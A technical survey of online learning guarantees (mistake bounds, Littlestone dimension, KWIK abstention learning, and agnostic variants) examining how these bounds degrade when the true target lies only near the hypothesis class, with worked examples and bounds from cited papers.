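# Mistake and Mentor-Query Guarantees When the True Environment Is Only Close to the Hypothesis Class

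## The guarantees and the assumption they share

Some learning algorithms have a proven limit on how often they will be wrong or have to ask for the answer. These limits come from online learning, the branch of learning theory in which inputs arrive one at a time and the learner must respond to each before the next arrives. The learner starts with a hypothesis class H, a set of candidate rules that each map inputs to outputs, and discards those that conflict with the correct answers it sees.

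Most of the proofs assume realizability, meaning that the target, the rule that generates the correct answers, is itself one of the candidates in H. This assumption is rarely safe in practice. A finite list of rules or a family of linear functions may well contain a rule close to the target but not the target itself. The effect on a guarantee then depends on which guarantee it is and on what "close" means.

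### Counting mistakes

The oldest of these guarantees comes from the mistake-bound model, which Nick Littlestone developed in the late 1980s. In each round, the environment presents an input, the learner predicts its label, and the environment reveals the correct label. A mistake bound limits the total number of wrong predictions, however long the run lasts. The bound must hold even if an adversary picks each input after seeing all the learner's earlier predictions.

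Suppose such an adversary waits for each prediction and then announces the opposite label, under the sole restriction that some hypothesis in H must agree with every label so far. The number of mistakes it can force on every deterministic learner is the Littlestone dimension of H. This is the depth of the deepest complete binary tree, with an input at each node and a label on each branch, in which every path from root to leaf agrees with some hypothesis in H. Littlestone proved that, in the realizable case, the best mistake bound for a deterministic learner equals this dimension exactly. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) restates the result.

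The learner that achieves it keeps a version space, the set of hypotheses that agree with all the data so far. For each new input, it finds which hypotheses would remain under each label and predicts the label that would leave the set of larger dimension. If the prediction is wrong, the remaining set has a dimension at least one lower than before, so the learner can make only finitely many mistakes.

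Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, illustrate their definitions with four threshold rules h₁ to h₄, where hᵢ labels a number x as +1 if x ≤ i and as −1 otherwise. An adversary can force two mistakes, but not a third, by first presenting x = 3, which splits the four rules into two pairs, and then splitting the remaining pair. The Littlestone dimension can be small even when the class is infinite. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) gives the example of singletons on the real line, where each rule labels one point positive and all others negative. Their Littlestone dimension is 1 because a learner can predict "negative" until its first mistake, which identifies the positive point.

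### Knowing what one knows

A mistake bound is little help when even one mistake is serious. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, proposed a stricter framework called KWIK learning, in which the learner may decline to predict, but any prediction it makes must be correct.

1. The learner and the environment both know H, an accuracy tolerance α (ε in the original paper) and a permitted failure probability δ.
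2. The environment picks a target h\* from H, adversarially.
3. At each step the environment picks an input x, again adversarially, and shows it to the learner.
4. The learner outputs either a prediction or the symbol ⊥, which stands for "I don't know".
5. If it predicts, the prediction must lie within α of h\*(x). One prediction outside that range makes the whole run a failure. The learner sees no label on these steps.
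6. If it abstains, the environment shows it the correct output, or a noisy observation of it.

An algorithm succeeds if each run fails with probability at most δ and the number of abstentions never exceeds a bound B(α, δ), which is ideally polynomial in 1/α, 1/δ and the parameters that describe H.

The simplest noisy case is a coin with an unknown chance of heads. The learner abstains for a fixed number of flips, averages what it sees, and predicts that average from then on. A standard concentration inequality shows that B = ln(2/δ)/(2α²) abstentions are enough to bring the average within α of the true chance with probability at least 1 − δ. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, 185 abstentions are enough.

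Mistake bounds and KWIK are the two ends of a trade-off between mistakes and abstentions. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) studies learners that may do some of both. Its setting becomes the mistake-bound model if abstentions are forbidden and KWIK if mistakes are forbidden. A KWIK algorithm can be turned into a mistake-bound algorithm with the same bound by guessing wherever it would have abstained. Converting in the other direction can make the bound exponentially larger. For singletons over strings of n bits, *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) contrasts one mistake with 2ⁿ − 1 abstentions, because a learner that must be certain has to rule out the strings one by one.

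Li and colleagues accepted that drawback because they had in mind agents whose choices determine what data they get. Their motivating example is an agent that repeatedly crosses a small graph by one of three routes. Each edge has a known vector of three numbers, and its cost is the dot product of that vector with a weight vector the agent does not know. The top route costs 12 and the middle one 13. The agent tries the middle route first and fits weights to the costs it observes. A natural fit matches all the data but predicts 14 for the top route, so the agent keeps taking the middle route and never collects the observation that would correct its prediction. A KWIK learner instead checks whether the costs seen so far determine the cost of each remaining edge. They do not for one edge on the top route, so the learner outputs ⊥. The agent then provisionally treats that edge as free, tries the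 top route, and finds that it costs less.

### The enumeration algorithm

For a finite class H with noise-free labels, Li and colleagues give a short algorithm. It starts with all of H as its version space. For each input, it computes the output of every remaining hypothesis. If they all agree, it predicts that output. Otherwise, it abstains, receives the correct label, and deletes every hypothesis whose output differs from the label.

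Enumeration makes no mistakes and abstains at most |H| − 1 times. In the paper's example, the owner of a bar with n regulars wants to predict which nights will have a fight. One unknown patron starts fights, and another unknown patron prevents them whenever present. With ten regulars, there are 1,024 possible groups of customers to memorize but only 90 ways to assign the two roles, so enumeration needs at most 89 abstentions.

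Some classes force |H| − 1 abstentions. With the four thresholds above, the adversary can present 2, then 3, then 4, answering +1 each time. Each of the first two answers eliminates only one rule, so a learner that must never err has to abstain on all three inputs. For 1,024 thresholds, the worst case is 10 mistakes for a learner that is allowed to err and 1,023 abstentions for one that is not.

The two halves of the guarantee have different proofs, and only one of them uses realizability. The limit on abstentions follows from counting. The algorithm abstains only when two remaining hypotheses disagree, so any label it receives eliminates at least one of them, and once a single hypothesis is left, no disagreement is possible. This argument doesn't depend on where the labels come from. The KWIK definition in fact requires the abstention bound to hold even for targets outside H, although the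 predictions may then be inaccurate. The guarantee of no mistakes does depend on realizability. Because the target is in H, it agrees with every label and the algorithm never deletes it, so whenever the remaining hypotheses agree, they agree with the target. If the target is not in H, the remaining hypotheses can all agree and still be wrong.

### One label that does not fit

A small example shows how badly this can go. The inputs are the numbers 1 to 100, and H contains three rules: *All* outputs 1 on every number, *None* outputs 0 on every number, and *Even* outputs 1 on even numbers and 0 on odd ones.

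If the target is exactly *All* and the first input is 7, the three hypotheses output 1, 0 and 0. The algorithm abstains, receives the label 1, deletes *None* and *Even*, and predicts correctly from then on.

Now let the target agree with *All* everywhere except on 7, where it outputs 0. No rule in H has that exception. The algorithm again abstains on 7, but this time the label is 0, so it deletes *All*, which would have been right on the other 99 inputs. Suppose 8 comes next. *None* outputs 0, *Even* outputs 1, and the label is 1, so the algorithm deletes *None*. That leaves only *Even*, which is wrong on the 49 odd numbers other than 7. The algorithm has abstained twice, which is |H| − 1, so the abstention bound holds. But it will never abstain again, and since KWIK reveals labels only after an abstention, it will never see another label and will make an error every time one of those 49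 numbers appears.

With only two possible labels, the algorithm cannot detect that the target lies outside H. It abstains only when the remaining hypotheses disagree, so at least one of them matches whichever label it receives. Numerical outputs sometimes make detection possible. If the three remaining hypotheses output 2, 5 and 9 and the label is 4, the algorithm eliminates all three, and the empty version space proves that the target lies outside H. But the algorithm then has no hypothesis left to predict with, because it has eliminated even the one that was off by only 1.

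### Agents that act

The same questions arise for agents that choose actions, a setting usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the world is in some state and the agent picks an action. The probabilities of the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for picking actions, and its value is the expected total reward from following it, often with later rewards given less weight.

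An agent that has to learn the transition probabilities can use a KWIK learner. With n states and m actions there are n²m probabilities, and Li and colleagues treat each as a coin of unknown bias, which gives a bound of order (n²m/α²) ln(nm/δ) abstentions. The agent can then plan with the transitions it has learned accurately and explore where the learner still abstains. A full table of transition probabilities can represent any MDP on those n states, so realizability fails only if the states leave out something that matters. More compact classes, such as linear models, need far less data but assume more about the environment. Guarantees in control engineering also depend on the class. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that existing methods could guarantee good performance only by assuming that the real system was among the models under consideration.

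Exploring is risky if some actions are irreversible. One remedy is to let the agent query a mentor, which means handing the choice of action on that step to a trusted policy, often a human. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, analyse a Bayesian agent that queries a mentor and otherwise takes the action with the best worst-case value over the world-models it still finds plausible. For this agent, "few mistakes" has two meanings: in the long run its policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's, and with high probability it never causes, on its own initiative, an event of a specified complexity that has not happened before. "Few queries" means that the probability of asking tends to zero, which does not give a number for the total. The proofs assume realizability for both the environment and the mentor, so the agent's world-models must include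 the true environment and its mentor-models must include the mentor's policy. Cohen and Hutter regard the assumption about the environment as innocuous if the class is vast enough, for instance all semicomputable stochastic world-models, but nobody can run an agent with that class.

### What "close" can mean

The target is *realizable* if it belongs to H, and *approximately realizable* if some hypothesis in H lies within a stated distance ε of it. The smallest such ε is the misspecification error. *Agnostic* learning assumes neither and compares the learner with the best available hypothesis, however poor. The term comes from *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning* (Kearns, Schapire and Sellie, 1994), where the learner must find a hypothesis whose expected loss is at most α above the lowest in a "touchstone" class. If that lowest loss is ε, the learner's expected loss is at most ε + α. Kearns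 and colleagues still assume that examples are drawn independently from one distribution, an assumption KWIK drops. Standard KWIK covers only learners that can represent the environment exactly, as Szita and Szepesvári (2011) point out in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*. Li and colleagues end their paper by listing the unrealizable case as an open problem.

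Results for approximately realizable targets use at least four different distances. Write f for the target and h for the hypothesis nearest to it.

The most demanding notion of closeness is **uniform error**, which requires |h(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every input x. An adversary therefore cannot choose an input on which h is off by more than ε.

For yes-or-no labels, a **count of exceptions** makes more sense. Zhang and Chaudhuri say there is an l-bias when the target disagrees with some hypothesis on at most l inputs. Filmus and colleagues count rounds instead, calling a sequence k-realizable when some hypothesis errs in at most k rounds. The two counts differ when inputs repeat. One exceptional input shown a thousand times is one exception for Zhang and Chaudhuri but a thousand bad rounds for Filmus and colleagues. k-realizability also allows the same input to carry different labels at different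 times, which no fixed target could produce.

An **average error** condition requires only that the expected gap between h(x) and f(x) be at most ε when x is drawn from a distribution D. This is usually the easiest of the conditions to check from data. However, the error can still be large on inputs that are rare under D, and an agent that changes its policy changes which inputs are rare.

Finally, when hypotheses output probabilities, one can ask for a small **divergence per step** between the forecast q and the true distribution p of the next observation. Cohen and Hutter use variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any one event. Another common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum over outcomes o of p(o) ln(p(o)/q(o)), which is infinite if q gives zero probability to an outcome that can happen.

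Two imperfect hypotheses show how much these distances can differ. One is *All* from the example above, which is wrong on one input in 100. The other assigns each label a probability of 0.50 of being 1, when the true probability is 0.51.

| Distance | Wrong on one input in 100 | Probability off by 0.01 on every input |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform error | 1 | 0.01 |
| Count of exceptions | 1 | 100 |
| Average error, all inputs equally likely | 0.01 | 0.01 |
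| KL divergence per step | infinite on that input, 0 elsewhere | about 0.0002 |

The two hypotheses have the same average error, but the first has the largest possible uniform error and the second has the largest possible number of exceptions. A theorem that tolerates "small misspecification" may therefore cover one of them and give no guarantee for the other.

### What a graceful bound would look like

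Suppose a learner makes at most B mistakes in the realizable case. Its guarantee degrades gracefully if, over T steps with misspecification error ε, it satisfies something like

mistakes ≤ B + C · ε · T,

where C is a constant of moderate size. With a count of exceptions the extra term would be C · l instead. Regret, the gap between the reward of a reference policy and that of the learner, summed over the run, can take the same form. For KWIK the natural version leaves the number of abstentions alone and widens the tolerance from α to α + Cε.

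When ε = 0, the extra term is zero and the bound is the original one. For any fixed ε above zero, the term grows with T, so even a graceful bound guarantees only a low rate of mistakes, not a finite number. The bound also depends heavily on C. With B = 20, ε = 0.001 and T = 10,000, a C of 2 allows 40 mistakes, while a C of 1,000 allows more mistakes than there are steps. In the example of enumeration on the numbers 1 to 100, a single exception raised the number of mistakes from zero to 49, and another pass through the same inputs would add 49 more with l still equal to 1.

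## Mistakes and abstentions when a few labels fit no hypothesis

In the example with the numbers 1 to 100, the learner never found out that *Even* was wrong, because under KWIK it doesn't see the label after a prediction. Sayedi and colleagues instead let the learner see the correct label after every round, whether it predicted or abstained, and make up to k mistakes. Under this rule, the next odd number would have shown that *Even* was wrong. The learner would have made one mistake instead of 49, but it would then have had no hypothesis left.

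### Trading mistakes for abstentions

Suppose first that the target is in H and that the learner may make one mistake. For each input, the learner counts how many of the remaining hypotheses give each label. If fewer than √|H| of them give the minority label, it predicts the majority label. Otherwise it abstains.

Each abstention removes at least √|H| hypotheses, whichever label is right, so the learner abstains at most √|H| times before its first mistake. It makes a mistake only when the minority is right, which leaves fewer than √|H| hypotheses. The learner can then switch to enumeration, which needs fewer than √|H| further abstentions. The total is at most 2√|H|, which for 1,000 hypotheses is 63 abstentions, compared with 999 for a learner that must never make a mistake.

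With k mistakes allowed, the same idea gives at most (k+1)|H|^(1/(k+1)) abstentions, which is 30 for 1,000 hypotheses and k = 2. Sayedi and colleagues point out that this is the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, with |H| floors and k + 1 eggs to break. A learner that always follows the majority never abstains and makes at most nine mistakes with 1,000 hypotheses, because each mistake at least halves the version space.

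Counting hypotheses takes too long when H is large, so Sayedi and colleagues also give fast algorithms for particular classes. One handles monotone disjunctions, which label an input positive if any variable in an unknown set of on/off variables is on. The algorithm sorts the n variables into relevant, irrelevant and undecided. If an input has exactly one undecided variable on and no relevant ones, the learner abstains, then uses the label to classify that variable as relevant or irrelevant.

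A single bad label can cause this algorithm to make many mistakes, even though the learner sees every label. Let n = 20, and let the true rule be "variable 1 is on", except that the input with only variable 2 on is also positive. If that input comes first, the algorithm adds variable 2 to its pool of relevant variables. It never removes a variable from that pool, so later labels can't correct the error. It then predicts "positive" whenever variable 2 is on, which is wrong on 262,143 inputs.

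### The best possible trade-off

The bound of Sayedi and colleagues depends only on the size of H, whereas Zhang and Chaudhuri find the best trade-off for each class. They call a round nontrivial if the learner errs or abstains. In the realizable case, their extended Littlestone dimension ELdim(H, k) is the largest number of nontrivial rounds that an adversary can force on every deterministic learner that never makes more than k mistakes.

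Formally, they define it with trees, as Littlestone did. Each node holds an input. Two solid edges lead from it, one per label, and the adversary follows one of them when the learner predicts wrongly. A dashed edge, parallel to one of the solid ones, fixes the label that the adversary reveals if the learner abstains. ELdim(H, k) is the largest m for which some tree has no root-to-leaf path shorter than m among the paths with at most k solid edges. For a finite class with more than one hypothesis and k ≥ 1, this gives a recursion:

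ELdim(H, k) = 1 + max over x and y of min{ ELdim(H with x→y, k), ELdim(H with x→−y, k−1) }.

The adversary chooses an input x on which hypotheses in H disagree, and a label y to reveal if the learner abstains. The learner can then either abstain, which reveals that the label is y and leaves its mistake budget unchanged, or predict y, which is wrong and uses up one of its allowed mistakes.

The optimal learner, SOA.DK (a "standard optimal algorithm" that can output "don't know"), follows the recursion directly. It keeps a version space V and a remaining budget k.

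1. If all hypotheses in V agree on the input, predict their label.
2. If they disagree and k = 0, abstain.
3. If they disagree and k > 0, compute three numbers. For each label, compute the ELdim of what would remain if predicting that label were a mistake, with budget k − 1. For abstaining, take the larger ELdim of the two possible remainders, with budget k. Choose the response with the smallest number.
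4. After a mistake or an abstention, delete the hypotheses that disagree with the revealed label. After a mistake, also lower k by one.

Suppose the learner has the four thresholds from the previous section, a budget of one mistake, and the input 2, which h₁ labels −1 and the others label +1. If it predicts +1 and is wrong, only h₁ remains, so the number is 0. If it predicts −1 and is wrong, the other three thresholds remain and the budget is used up, so the number is 2. If it abstains, the number is 1. SOA.DK therefore predicts +1.

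For any finite class, Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that the number t of nontrivial rounds satisfies

C(t,0) + C(t,1) + … + C(t,k+1) ≤ |H|,

where C(t,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from t. A class of thresholds reaches this limit exactly. For 1,000 thresholds the worst case is 999 nontrivial rounds with k = 0, 44 with k = 1 and 18 with k = 2.

### Adding the exceptions to the class

Suppose the target disagrees with some hypothesis in H on at most l inputs, and let l be the misspecification error. Real-valued KWIK can allow predictions that are slightly off, but a prediction of a yes-or-no label is either right or wrong, so any exception the learner doesn't predict correctly counts as a mistake or an abstention.

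Zhang and Chaudhuri make the problem realizable again by replacing H with Hˡ, the class of all rules that differ from some member of H on at most l inputs. They then run SOA.DK on Hˡ. In the example with *All*, *None* and *Even*, H¹ contains 303 rules: the three originals and 100 one-exception variants of each. The target is now one of them, and a learner with k = 0 again makes no mistakes. But any number it has not yet seen could be the exception, so it may have to abstain on all 100 numbers and memorize their labels instead of generalizing.

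With infinitely many inputs, memorizing never ends. Let H contain a single rule, which labels everything +1, and let the target be this rule with up to l exceptions. The adversary shows a new input in every round and responds as follows:

- If the learner predicts +1, the adversary announces −1 and uses up one exception.
- If the learner predicts −1, the adversary announces +1, which uses up nothing.
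- If the learner abstains, the adversary announces +1.

The adversary can make at least the first l predictions mistakes. A learner that guarantees at most k mistakes, with k < l, can therefore predict at most k times and must abstain on every other input. The labels it sees after abstaining don't help, because a long run of +1 labels is consistent with all the exceptions being still to come. If each abstention is a query to a human mentor, the mentor has to keep answering queries forever.

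A learner allowed l mistakes can predict +1 every time and never abstain, but if it is allowed only l − 1, its abstentions have no finite bound. The same adversary works when any other hypothesis replaces the constant rule, so the KWIK guarantee of no mistakes fails at l = 1 for every class with infinitely many inputs.

For some infinite classes, the threshold is higher. Let H be the class of all rules that output −1 on at most d inputs and +1 elsewhere, which has Littlestone dimension d. With l exceptions, the target can output −1 on up to l + d inputs, and the learner cannot tell the exceptions from the inputs that the rule labels −1. Zhang and Chaudhuri show that any learner guaranteeing fewer than l + d mistakes can be forced to abstain an unlimited number of times. This class requires d mistakes even without exceptions, so the exceptions again add l to the minimum.

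Randomizing does not avoid this problem. Zhang and Chaudhuri let the learner assign probabilities to +1, −1 and abstaining, and count its expected mistakes and expected abstentions. The adversary sees the probabilities before it chooses the label. In the one-rule example with l = 2, suppose the learner must keep its expected mistakes at or below 1. Whenever the learner gives +1 a probability above 0.6, the adversary answers −1. Two such rounds would add more than 1.2 expected mistakes, so this can happen at most once. In every other round, the learner puts at least 0.4 on −1 and abstaining combined, and the adversary answers +1. The probability on −1 then counts as expected mistakes, so it can total at most 1 over all these rounds. The rest must go to abstaining, so expected abstentions grow without limit.

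### How many extra mistakes are enough

If the learner may make at least l mistakes, finite classes become manageable again. Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that for k ≥ l, SOA.DK run on Hˡ has at most

e(k+1)|H|^(1/(k+1−l))

nontrivial rounds, where e ≈ 2.718. The proof counts the label patterns that a class can produce along a tree of depth t. H alone produces at most |H| patterns, and l exceptions multiply this by at most C(t,0) + … + C(t,l). The limit on t is therefore the earlier inequality with this factor on the right-hand side. The formula above is a simplification of that inequality, and a rather loose one.

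The table below gives the bounds for 1,000 hypotheses and infinitely many inputs. The second column counts only abstentions, and the others count both mistakes and abstentions.

| Mistakes allowed (k) | No exceptions, Sayedi and colleagues | No exceptions, sharper bound | One exception, simplified formula | One exception, before simplifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 | 999 | no finite bound | no finite bound |
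| 1 | 63 | 44 | 5,437 | 1,999 |
| 2 | 30 | 18 | 258 | 77 |
| 3 | 22 | 12 | 109 | 29 |

The exponent depends on k and l only through k − l. One exception uses up one allowed mistake and leaves the learner roughly where it would be with a budget of k − 1 and no exceptions, apart from a moderate factor. So the guarantee weakens gradually if the mistake budget can grow with l, but breaks down if the budget must stay fixed, which is a problem for anyone who chose KWIK because even one mistake was unacceptable.

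The bound for infinite classes is weaker. For a class of Littlestone dimension d and k ≥ l + d, it is (k+1)e^((2k+2)/(k+1−l−d)). With d = l = 1, the bound is 1,210 nontrivial rounds for k = 2 and 218 for k = 3.

Both bounds require the learner to be given l, or an upper limit on it, before it starts, since otherwise it cannot construct Hˡ. A repeated exception adds nothing to either bound, because the learner stores the label. Zhang and Chaudhuri also cover the stricter count of bad rounds by attaching the round number to each input, so that no input repeats.

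### Learners that never abstain

The collapse comes from capping the mistakes. Agnostic online learning has no such cap: the learner predicts in every round, and the theory compares its mistakes with those of the best hypothesis. Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz (2009), in *Agnostic Online Learning*, extended Littlestone's theory to this setting. If the best hypothesis in a finite class errs in at most M rounds, a randomized learner can keep its expected mistakes below

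M + √(2M ln|H|) + ln|H|.

For 1,000 hypotheses, this bound is about 7 mistakes when M = 0 and rises gradually, to 12 when M = 1 and 144 when M = 100. For infinite classes, the Littlestone dimension times ln T replaces ln|H|, where T is the number of rounds. If the learner is given no upper limit on M, its regret is at most √(½ T ln|H|), or 186 extra mistakes in 10,000 rounds with 1,000 hypotheses.

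These results require the environment to fix each label before it sees the learner's random choice. Otherwise, it could contradict every prediction. Even with a class of just two rules, "always 0" and "always 1", the learner would then err in all T rounds, while one of the rules would err in at most half of them. An adversary can do this to a deterministic learner because it can work out each prediction in advance. This is why the best bound that Filmus and colleagues prove has a 2M term for deterministic learners and an M term for randomized ones. In both bounds, the remaining terms are of order d + √(Md) or smaller, where d is the Littlestone dimension.

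Random errors do much less harm than errors an adversary places. Ben-David and colleagues also consider labels that come from a hypothesis in H but are flipped independently in each round with probability at most γ < 1/2. They count a mistake only when the learner disagrees with the true label, not the noisy one. The expected number of mistakes is at most ln|H| / (1 − 2√(γ(1−γ))). With 1,000 hypotheses and a 1/4 chance of each label being flipped, the learner makes at most 52 mistakes on average, however long the run lasts. But this result still assumes much of realizability, since the rule underneath the noise is in H.

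### Charging for each abstention

A learner can also abstain without any cap on its mistakes if each abstention carries a penalty. *Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017) sets the penalty at 1 for a mistake and at a fixed c between 0 and 1 for an abstention. The learner chooses among K pairs, each with a predictor and a rule for when to abstain. Its regret is its total penalty minus that of the best pair, which may itself make mistakes.

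The label stays hidden after an abstention, so the learner knows the loss of the pairs that would also have abstained, which is c, but not the loss of those that would have predicted. The algorithm of Cortes and colleagues chooses pairs at random and divides each loss it observes by the probability of observing it, which gives rarely observed losses more weight. Its regret is at most √(2(c²+1)T ln K). With K = 1,000 pairs, c = 0.1 and T = 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 374.

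Against the one-rule adversary, always abstaining gives a loss of cT, while always predicting +1 gives a loss of at most l. A learner with low regret must therefore predict most of the time and accept some mistakes. This is sensible if a mistake is as bad as a fixed number of abstentions, but it doesn't protect someone who cannot tolerate the mistakes, because the bound limits only the total loss.

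Hidden labels can also increase the number of mistakes that exceptions cause. In *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, Chase and Mehalel (2025) study a learner that never abstains and sees the label only when it predicts 1, as with a spam filter whose user never opens the spam folder. Suppose again that the best hypothesis errs in at most M of the T rounds. For the classes they call hard, the number of mistakes grows like √(TM) for deterministic learners and like M + √T for randomized ones, up to constants and logarithms. With T = 10,000 and M = 100, these expressions equal 1,000 and 200.

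Their argument for the deterministic case starts by splitting the 10,000 rounds into ten phases of 1,000. In each phase a different hypothesis predicts 1 and all the others predict 0, and whenever the learner predicts 1 the adversary reveals a 0. If the learner predicts 1 at least 100 times in every phase, it makes at least 1,000 mistakes. If it predicts 1 fewer than 100 times in some phase, the label may have been 1 in all the other rounds of that phase. In that case the learner has made more than 900 mistakes, while that phase's hypothesis has made fewer than 100.

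### Corrupted inputs with correct labels

Recent work on abstention mostly changes an assumption other than realizability. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, consider a stream of inputs drawn independently from one distribution, into which an adversary may inject any number of its own. The learner doesn't know which inputs were injected. Mistakes count on all inputs, but abstentions count only on the clean ones. Every label, including those of the injected inputs, comes from a target in H, so the setting is realizable.

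Free abstentions on injected inputs allow much stronger guarantees. Thresholds on the interval from 0 to 1 have infinite Littlestone dimension, so a learner that must always predict has no finite mistake bound against an adversary. But the VC dimension of thresholds, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way, is only 1. Goel and colleagues show that a learner that can abstain freely on injected inputs and knows the clean distribution has total error of order d² log T, where d is now the VC dimension.

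In *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026) improve this to order d log T mistakes and at most two expected abstentions on clean inputs. Their learner scores the version space by how many ways it could still label fresh clean inputs. It abstains if each label would leave more than three quarters of the score, and otherwise predicts the label that would leave more. Each mistake therefore cuts the score by at least a quarter. The score starts below (1+T)ᵈ and never falls below 1, so the learner makes at most 32 mistakes when d = 1 and T = 10,000.

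The guarantees are weaker when the learner does not know the clean distribution. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension, provided the adversary fixes its injections in advance. Mistakes and wrongful abstentions both grow roughly like T^(3/4) when the two are balanced. Blanchard and colleagues improve the bound on the sum of mistakes and wrongful abstentions to order √(dT) and prove that no learner can do better in general.

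All three papers assume realizability, and the proof of the 32-mistake bound depends on it. The number of hypotheses in the version space never falls below 1 only because the target is never deleted. A single label that fits no hypothesis can empty the version space, and the mistake bound then no longer holds.

The learner can still handle a fixed number of exceptions by the same method that Zhang and Chaudhuri use. Adding l exceptions to a class of VC dimension d gives a class of VC dimension less than 5(d + l), so the mistake bound becomes order (d + l) log T when the clean distribution is known. This does not conflict with the one-rule adversary, because the learner may make more than l mistakes and is not penalized for abstaining on injected inputs. But if the labels are wrong at a constant rate, l grows with T and the bound becomes useless.

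Goel and colleagues remark that their model extends naturally to adversarial labels. The only successor here that gives up realizability is Heinzler's (2025) master's thesis, *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, which also corrects some of the arguments in the original paper. Heinzler proves bounds on expected mistakes and abstentions for thresholds on an interval when random noise flips some of the labels. The main difficulty is deciding when to update. In the realizable setting the learner can delete a hypothesis after a single contrary label, but with noise it has to wait for more evidence, and the adversary chooses some of the inputs on which that evidence arrives.

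## Agnostic KWIK learning and what it gives reinforcement learning

KWIK learning with numerical outputs can allow for a class that is only close to the truth, because a predicted cost or probability can be slightly off and still be useful. In 2011, Szita and Szepesvári introduced agnostic KWIK learning, which allows a nonzero approximation error. They showed that an efficient agnostic KWIK learner still leads to an efficient reinforcement learning agent, but that learning can be substantially slower than in the standard framework, even for simple problems.

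### The relaxed requirement

Let ε be the uniform error, so that some hypothesis in H is within ε of the target on every input. As Balsubramani remarks, ordinary KWIK's accuracy requirement makes no sense when the target is outside H, and the way to extend the definition is to relax that requirement.

A natural relaxation widens the tolerance to α + Cε, for some fixed C, and keeps the other KWIK rules. The learner can reduce α by abstaining more often, but more data cannot reduce ε, which depends only on the class. The constant C sets how many times worse than the nearest hypothesis the learner may be.

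For a finite class with noise-free labels, a small change to the enumeration algorithm is enough, provided the learner knows ε:

1. Compute the outputs of all remaining hypotheses on the input.
2. If the highest and lowest outputs differ by at most 2ε, predict the midpoint.
3. Otherwise abstain, and delete every hypothesis that is more than ε away from the revealed label.

The nearest hypothesis is always within ε of the label, so the learner never deletes it. The learner predicts only when the remaining hypotheses' outputs span at most 2ε. Their midpoint is then within ε of the nearest hypothesis's output, and so within 2ε of the truth. When the learner abstains, the highest and lowest outputs are more than 2ε apart, so they can't both be within ε of the label, and the label eliminates at least one hypothesis. The learner therefore abstains at most |H| − 1 times, as in the realizable case.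 For example, suppose three hypotheses output 2, 5 and 9, the label is 4, and ε = 1. This learner keeps the hypothesis that output 5, whereas plain enumeration would delete all three because none matches the label exactly.

The factor of 2 is the best possible. Let H contain two rules, one that always outputs −ε and one that always outputs +ε, and let the adversary present a new input each time. If the learner abstains, the adversary reveals the label 0, which is within ε of both rules. If the learner predicts 0 or less, the adversary sets the true value to 2ε, which is within ε of the upper rule. If the learner predicts more than 0, the adversary sets the true value to −2ε, which is within ε of the lower rule. Either way the prediction is off by at least 2ε. A learner that guarantees an error below 2ε must therefore abstain on every input, even though H has only two rules. A learner that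 is allowed an error of 2ε can predict 0 every time and never abstain.

### Learning from sampled outcomes

An agent learning transition probabilities observes only one next state drawn from the true distribution, not the probabilities themselves. Finite classes are still learnable in this setting, with distance measured as variation distance.

The learner abstains whenever two remaining hypotheses, h and h′, give distributions more than 2ε + α apart. It then checks whether the observed next state is one to which h gives more probability than h′ does. If h is the hypothesis nearest to the truth, the probability of observing such a state is at least α/2 above the average of the two hypotheses' forecasts for it. After 2 ln(|H|/δ)/α² comparisons of the same pair, the learner can delete the hypothesis whose forecasts fit the observations worse. The probability that it ever deletes the nearest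 hypothesis is at most δ over the whole run. When all the remaining hypotheses agree to within 2ε + α, the learner predicts with any one of them, and its error is at most 3ε + α.

The learner abstains at most |H|(|H|−1) ln(|H|/δ)/α² times in total. For ten hypotheses, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 47,700. The bound is large, but it does not depend on ε. For finite classes, the guarantee therefore degrades gracefully, since misspecification widens the tolerance without increasing the bound.

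### Linear functions are much harder

Zhang and Chaudhuri describe Szita and Szepesvári's algorithms as methods for online regression, where the learner predicts a number. The standard class for regression is the linear functions, and with this class a small ε can multiply the number of abstentions.

Suppose the target is close to θx, where x lies between 0 and 1 and the unknown slope θ lies between −1 and 1. If the target is exactly θx, the learner can find θ by abstaining on one nonzero input and dividing the label by x. Now suppose the target can differ from θx by up to ε, and the learner's predictions must be accurate to within 3ε. A label of 0 at x then shows only that θ lies between −ε/x and +ε/x, which is a wide range if x is small.

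The adversary exploits this by starting with an input slightly above 2ε. The slope could still be 1 or −1, so no prediction is guaranteed to be within 3ε of the target, and the learner abstains. The adversary then reveals 0 and roughly doubles the input. At the new input, the slopes consistent with that answer give outputs from just below −2ε to just above 2ε, and the target can lie up to ε outside that range, so the learner must abstain again. The doubling continues until the input exceeds 1. The adversary forces nine abstentions for ε = 0.001 and 19 for ε = 0.000001, compared with one in the realizable case.

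A smaller error causes more abstentions because the promised accuracy of 3ε also becomes stricter. If the learner is allowed an additional tolerance of α = 0.01, one abstention is again enough when ε = 0.000001. The extra abstentions come from requiring accuracy close to the misspecification error.

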